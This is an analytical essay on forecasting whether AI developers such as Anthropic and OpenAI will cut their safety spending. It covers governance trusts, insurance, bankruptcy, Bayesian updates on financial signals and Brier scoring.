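Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors, according to the cover of its prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly, so it could protect a safety budget only by choosing directors who would insist on one. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

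Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and issuing more ordinary shares doesn't dilute their voting power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote through a cost-cutting plan that the founders oppose, so the founders' own willingness to pay for safety matters more than any formal rule.

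The trust's designers wrote in 2023, in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that a large enough majority of shareholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow over time. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the trust has the most power. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the whole board.

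At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and the foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. A veto can stop a release, but it doesn't require the company to spend money. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studied both companies with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that OpenAI's current arrangement constrains the foundation's directors no more than the old one did in 2023. Nearly all of those directors also sit on the company's board.

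Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to change its 2025 agreement with them if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027 and struggled to fill a funding round. The floor could therefore weaken when money gets tight, so a request to the attorneys general would be a good reason to raise P(cut | dependent).

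### Insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster has a reason to prevent one. It can charge careful companies less, refuse to cover careless ones and require safety work as a condition of the policy. But insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. He expects that to happen most often with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because a company's own customers don't punish it for those.

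Trout doesn't think the AI industry will reach that point on its own. He proposes a law that makes developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer that they own together, and forbids each developer to use an insurance company of its own. He works for a company that insures AI risks and has an interest in such a law, although it didn't fund the research. Other legal scholars point out that insurers have underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to complete checklists instead of preventing harm.

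Insurance can't currently support much of a safety budget. In the last section's example, safety work costing $1 billion a year halved a 1% yearly chance of disaster. If an insurer covered Anthropic for up to $10 billion, a fair premium discount for that work would be 0.5% of the cover, or $50 million a year. The discount would pay for the work only if the cover reached $200 billion. Nolan reports that Anthropic doubts whether any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

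### Takeover and bankruptcy

A floor is most useful if it still holds after a developer has failed or changed hands.

| Floor | After a takeover | In an American bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binds the new owner | Applies while the company offers its models in the EU |
| State laws | Bind the new owner, with a possible gap | Apply while the company operates |
| White House accord | The buyer can ignore it | The company can ignore it |
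| Anthropic's trust and founder share | Last only if the buyer agrees | Probably end with the old shares |
| OpenAI's foundation | Depends on the buyer and the attorneys general | Its shares could lose their value, but the attorneys general could object |
| Insurance | The buyer arranges its own | May lapse if nobody pays the premiums |

State laws may not cover a company that buys only a failed developer's models. California's law places duties on companies that have trained a very large model or begun to, so a buyer that had never trained one might argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

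Ownership rules can last for years under a new owner and still fail when they become expensive. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement caused no public trouble for two decades. In 2021 the board refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli partner, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value over the following months, though other things may have contributed. The next year Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

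A buyer of Anthropic would know this history and would probably insist on ending the trust before paying. The founders could refuse to sell, since their votes make an unwanted merger very difficult, but refusing would be harder if the company couldn't pay its bills.

Bankruptcy threatens a company's ownership rules more than it threatens safety laws. Regulators can keep enforcing safety laws while a company reorganises, though they generally can't collect fines in the meantime. Shareholders are paid last, so if the company owes more than it is worth, the reorganisation plan usually cancels the old shares and gives new ones to the creditors. Anthropic's trust and founders hold their power through special shares with no financial value, so they would have little to bargain with.

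Lenders who fund a company during bankruptcy usually approve its spending in advance, often line by line. If an AI developer went bankrupt, these lenders would want to protect its models from theft, because the models are most of what the company could sell. They would have much less reason to pay for alignment research that might produce results only after the company had repaid them.

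## Combining the two forecasts and keeping them up to date

The invented developer from the cash forecast has a 30% chance of having enough cash for the coming year, a 46% chance of needing new capital and getting it, and a 24% chance of running out. Suppose the chance of a large safety cut (a fall of at least 25% in safety spending) is 0.10, 0.25 and 0.80 in those three conditions. The formula then gives:

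P(cut) = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.46 × 0.25 + 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.030 + 0.115 + 0.192 = 0.337

So the chance of a large cut is about 34%. About 43% of that chance (0.145 out of 0.337) comes from cases in which the developer never runs out of cash. Counting only the cuts that follow a financial collapse would give 19%.

### When the financial model stops mattering

The three response chances are less certain than the cash figures. The studies of airlines, factories and mines suggest that a shortage of money multiplies the chance of a cut by about 1.5, not 2.5. The 0.80 also depends on the assumption that a developer without cash usually closes down instead of operating under court protection.

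The table covers three sets of response chances and three levels of next year's costs. Costs had the largest effect on the chance of running out of cash, which was 15%, 24% and 36% at the three cost levels.

| Chance of a cut if cash is enough / dependent / out | Costs of $110 billion | $135 billion | $160 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.25 / 0.80 (original) | 22% | 34% | 45% |
| 0.10 / 0.15 / 0.15 (closer to the studies) | 11% | 14% | 15% |
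| 0.30 / 0.25 / 0.40 (customers want every chip) | 31% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the financial model hardly affects the answer, because even a rich developer is under so much pressure to move chips from safety to customers that its money doesn't protect its safety work. In the middle row, all the work on costs changes the answer by four points.

Moving probability from one condition to another changes the total chance of a cut by the amount moved times the difference between their response chances. Shifting 10 points from "dependent" to "out" adds 5.5 points with the original set of response chances, but nothing with the middle set. It's worth checking these differences before spending another week on the revenue model.

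Even P(cut | out), the chance that safety work is cut if the developer runs out of cash, matters little when running out is very unlikely. If Anthropic has a 1% yearly chance of running out, raising P(cut | out) from 0.15 to 0.95 adds only 0.8 points to the yearly chance of a cut. For OpenAI, with a 3% to 10% yearly chance of running out, the same increase adds 2 to 8 points.

### Updating after a weak quarter

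Suppose the invented developer now reports a weak quarter. The forecaster has to judge how likely such a quarter would be if revenue were on course to triple, to double or to grow by 30%. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to get the new probabilities, multiplying each of these likelihoods by the earlier probability of that growth rate and dividing each result by the sum of the three products.

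| Revenue growth | Probability before | Chance of a weak quarter | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Doubles | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.51 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.340 | 1.00 |

The chance that investors refuse is still 20% if revenue doubles and 60% if it grows by 30%, so the chance of running out of cash rises from 24% to about 39%. The chance of a large safety cut rises from 34% to about 45%. Only the ratios between the three likelihoods matter, so using 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 would give the same result.

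If the quarter hadn't been weak, the chance of running out would have fallen to 16% and the chance of a cut to 28%. Weighted by how likely each kind of quarter was (34% and 66%), the two possible forecasts of a cut average 34%. This average has to equal the original forecast, because a forecaster who expects the next report to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.

*CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models write forecasting questions, relies on the same identity. The models write "cruxes", questions that resolve before a longer-term question and change what people believe about it. The question about the weak quarter is a moderately good crux, because the forecast of a cut differs by 17 points depending on the answer.

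The likelihoods should reflect why the quarter was weak. OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in October and November largely because its GPT-6.2 model had a poor debut, according to people cited by Hindustan Times. A company with good prospects can still release an unpopular model. If the likelihoods for the invented developer were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 instead, the chance of running out would rise only to 34%.

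The forecast already gives a lower chance of funding when growth is slower, so lowering that chance again would be an overreaction without news about the investors themselves. For example, Dina relays a Financial Times report in which two investors said OpenAI might have to list below its $1.25 trillion valuation unless sentiment improves. If similar news took 10 percentage points off the invented developer's chance of funding in the two slower cases, its chance of running out of money would be 48%.

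The other mistake is to count one piece of news twice. For example, the price of insurance against an Oracle default jumped after the news that OpenAI had missed a target, probably in reaction to it. Treating such a move as a second weak quarter would raise the chance of running out of money from 39% to 49%.

### What to watch

Accounts, commitments, bond prices and customer losses mostly change the probabilities of the three financial conditions. Staff departures, compute shares, evaluation time and policy changes are evidence about the developer's willingness to pay for safety work, so they should change the response probabilities or the final forecast directly.

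| Signal | How often it appears | What should raise the chance of a cut | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly accounts | Every three months for listed companies, by leak for OpenAI | Burn above forecast, or cash below it | Revaluations and payment timing can hide the trend |
| Compute commitments | With each new contract | More fixed payments without more revenue | Totals mix minimum and maximum payments, and extra chips can ease pressure on safety compute |
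| Bond and default-insurance prices | Every trading day | Extra yield rising faster than at similar companies | Prices also follow the whole market and the supplier's own debts |
| Customer losses | Quarterly counts, occasional news | Large customers leaving or spending less | Yearly totals react late, and idle chips make safety compute cheaper to keep |
| Safety staff departures | Irregularly, through posts and professional profiles | Senior people leaving, or exits outpacing hires | Some turnover is normal |
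| Safety share of compute | Regularly for Anthropic if it keeps its word, rarely for others | A fall lasting several weeks under an unchanged counting rule | One large training run lowers the share |
| Evaluation time before release | With each major model | Outside testers getting less time | Automated tests can be faster without being worse |
| Safety policies | Perhaps once or twice a year per developer | A commitment removed or made conditional | A policy can change while the budget stays the same |

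Quarterly accounts may become less frequent. The SEC, the American securities regulator, has proposed letting companies report every six months and expects to finish several of its reforms in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). If Anthropic switched, a slump that began in July might not appear in its accounts until the following February or March. Large companies may keep publishing quarterly figures anyway because analysts would object if they stopped, as panelists suggested in The Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026). Companies that often raise capital may also need quarterly figures. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the proposal understates the harm of less frequent reporting.

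New compute contracts are often announced without a price, but OpenAI's contract with Oracle can be used for a rough estimate. In November OpenAI agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity from the cloud company TensorWave for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The Oracle contract is worth about $300 billion for up to 4.5 gigawatts over about five years, according to the German investor article *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). That is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, and at that rate the TensorWave deal would cost about $37 billion, or $6 billion a year. TensorWave uses AMD chips and may charge less, and OpenAI may already have included the cost in its forecast.

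Comparing commitments requires figures from the same source. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put Anthropic's contracts at $671.5 billion on 14 November, four days after Anthropic reported $900.9 billion. Anyone who switched from the company's figure to the tracker's would record a $229 billion reduction that never happened. The tracker is still useful for contract terms, such as Anthropic's right to end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. That right wouldn't help if Anthropic were the one in trouble. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

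Suppliers' share prices are even harder to interpret than their bonds. On 4 December, Microsoft's shares fell 3.7% and CoreWeave's fell 12.2%, even though OpenAI could account for as much as 37% of Microsoft's order backlog and at most about 17% of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave's shares probably fell further because the company has a lot of debt, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about OpenAI.

Anthropic counts its large customers by how much they spent over the past twelve months, so the count is slow to reflect departures. A customer that had been spending $1 million a year would still be counted among those spending at least $100,000 for more than ten months after it left. Quarterly revenue shows the loss much sooner. According to Financial Express, more than half of these customers now use both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end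 of 2025. That may be a better sign of loyalty, because customers who rely on two products are probably harder to lose.

Forecasters need to compare staff departures with normal turnover. If a developer has 300 safety staff and a tenth of them leave each year, two or three leave in a typical month, and six or more leave by chance in about one month out of 24. Anthropic's listing will add departures unrelated to safety budgets, since some employees will be able to sell shares and retire.

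A resignation by the head of a safety team can still change the forecast more than a quarterly report. Suppose the invented developer, before its weak quarter, had a 40% chance of losing that person if a large cut were under way and a 10% chance otherwise. A resignation would raise the forecast from 34% to 67%, and no resignation would lower it to 25%, a gap of 42 points. If a cut only doubled the chance of a resignation, from 10% to 20%, a resignation would raise the forecast to 50%. These likelihoods are guesses, and people have resigned from OpenAI and other developers after arguments about many things besides money.

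### Keeping score

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Suppose someone gives three events chances of 80%, 70% and 10%, and only the first happens:

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.18

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. The meteorologist Glenn Brier's original method counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as large, which matters when comparing published results.

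In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sought a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a cut is 34%, forecasting 34% gives an average score of 0.22, while forecasting "no cut" with certainty gives 0.34.

A Brier score of 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, is too easy a standard for rare events. If each developer has a 6% chance of making large safety cuts in a given year, as the thin record since 2023 suggests, someone who always answers 6% will average 0.056 without looking at any accounts. A forecaster who scores 0.10 beats the 50% standard but does worse than this 6% baseline. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. Here it is 1 − 0.10/0.056, or about −0.8, and any value below zero is worse than the baseline.

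A question about 2030 takes years to resolve, and its answer depends heavily on luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) bounds the effect of luck on a comparison between two forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions is less than δ/√N. With forecasts about 0.1 apart and 100 questions, that is less than 0.01, so only a score gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, is convincing.

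Most real differences in skill are smaller than that. A forecaster whose probabilities are each 10 points off does worse than a perfect one by only 0.1², or 0.01, on average. Detecting that gap could take up to 400 questions. If the probabilities are each 20 points off, the gap is 0.04, and detecting it could take up to 100 questions.

A forecaster who asks five questions about each of five developers every quarter has 100 answers after a year. They carry less information than 100 independent answers, because one bad quarter can decide several of them. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, acknowledges that its statistics could overstate their certainty for this reason. If the five answers about one developer in one quarter have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and a slump that hits every developer would reduce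 that further. Even so, the forecaster can use them in 2027 to correct the forecast for 2030.

Short-dated questions should be uncertain, reward research and have an answer that somebody publishes before the closing date, according to a checklist in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). These would suit the first half of 2027:

- Will OpenAI announce by 31 March that it has raised at least $20 billion in its current funding round?
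- Will Anthropic report fourth-quarter revenue of at least $22 billion by 30 April?
- Will the average safety share of research compute that Anthropic publishes for the half-year be at least 5%? If it publishes none by 31 August, the question is void.
- Will an outside evaluator say that it had at least two weeks with OpenAI's next flagship model before release?

The funding question bears most directly on whether OpenAI runs out of cash. The evaluation question is almost irrelevant to cash but gives some evidence about priorities. A mix of questions is useful because someone can be good at forecasting revenue and bad at forecasting what managers will decide.

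### Presenting the result

A single percentage hides how much it depends on guesses, and a long list of scenarios leaves the reader to do the forecasting. For the invented developer after its weak quarter, a useful summary might be:

There is about a 45% chance that the developer's safety spending falls by at least 25% next year. Other reasonable assumptions give anything from 15% to 58%. The 45% estimate assumes costs of $135 billion and an 80% chance that running out of cash leads to a large cut. Closing a $60 billion funding round would lower the estimate to about 23%, and a second weak quarter would raise it to about 52%.

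The 15% comes from using response chances closer to those in the studies, and the 58% comes from raising costs to $160 billion. The range therefore shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. Readers may need to be told that it isn't a forecast of the size of the cut. The 45% is the forecast to score.

Listing what would change the forecast also exposes weak reasoning. Cancelling $25 billion of next year's compute would lower the invented estimate to about 35% if the conditional probabilities stayed the same. But chips would be scarcer, so P(cut | enough) and P(cut | dependent) should probably rise. A forecaster who can't say which effect is larger should widen the range instead of reporting 35%.

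Each new version of the forecast should include its date, the old number, and one line on what changed. For this developer, the entry would read "34% to 45%, weak quarter". If the next entry is "45% to 30%" with no reason given, the forecaster has probably changed an assumption about the managers without noticing.
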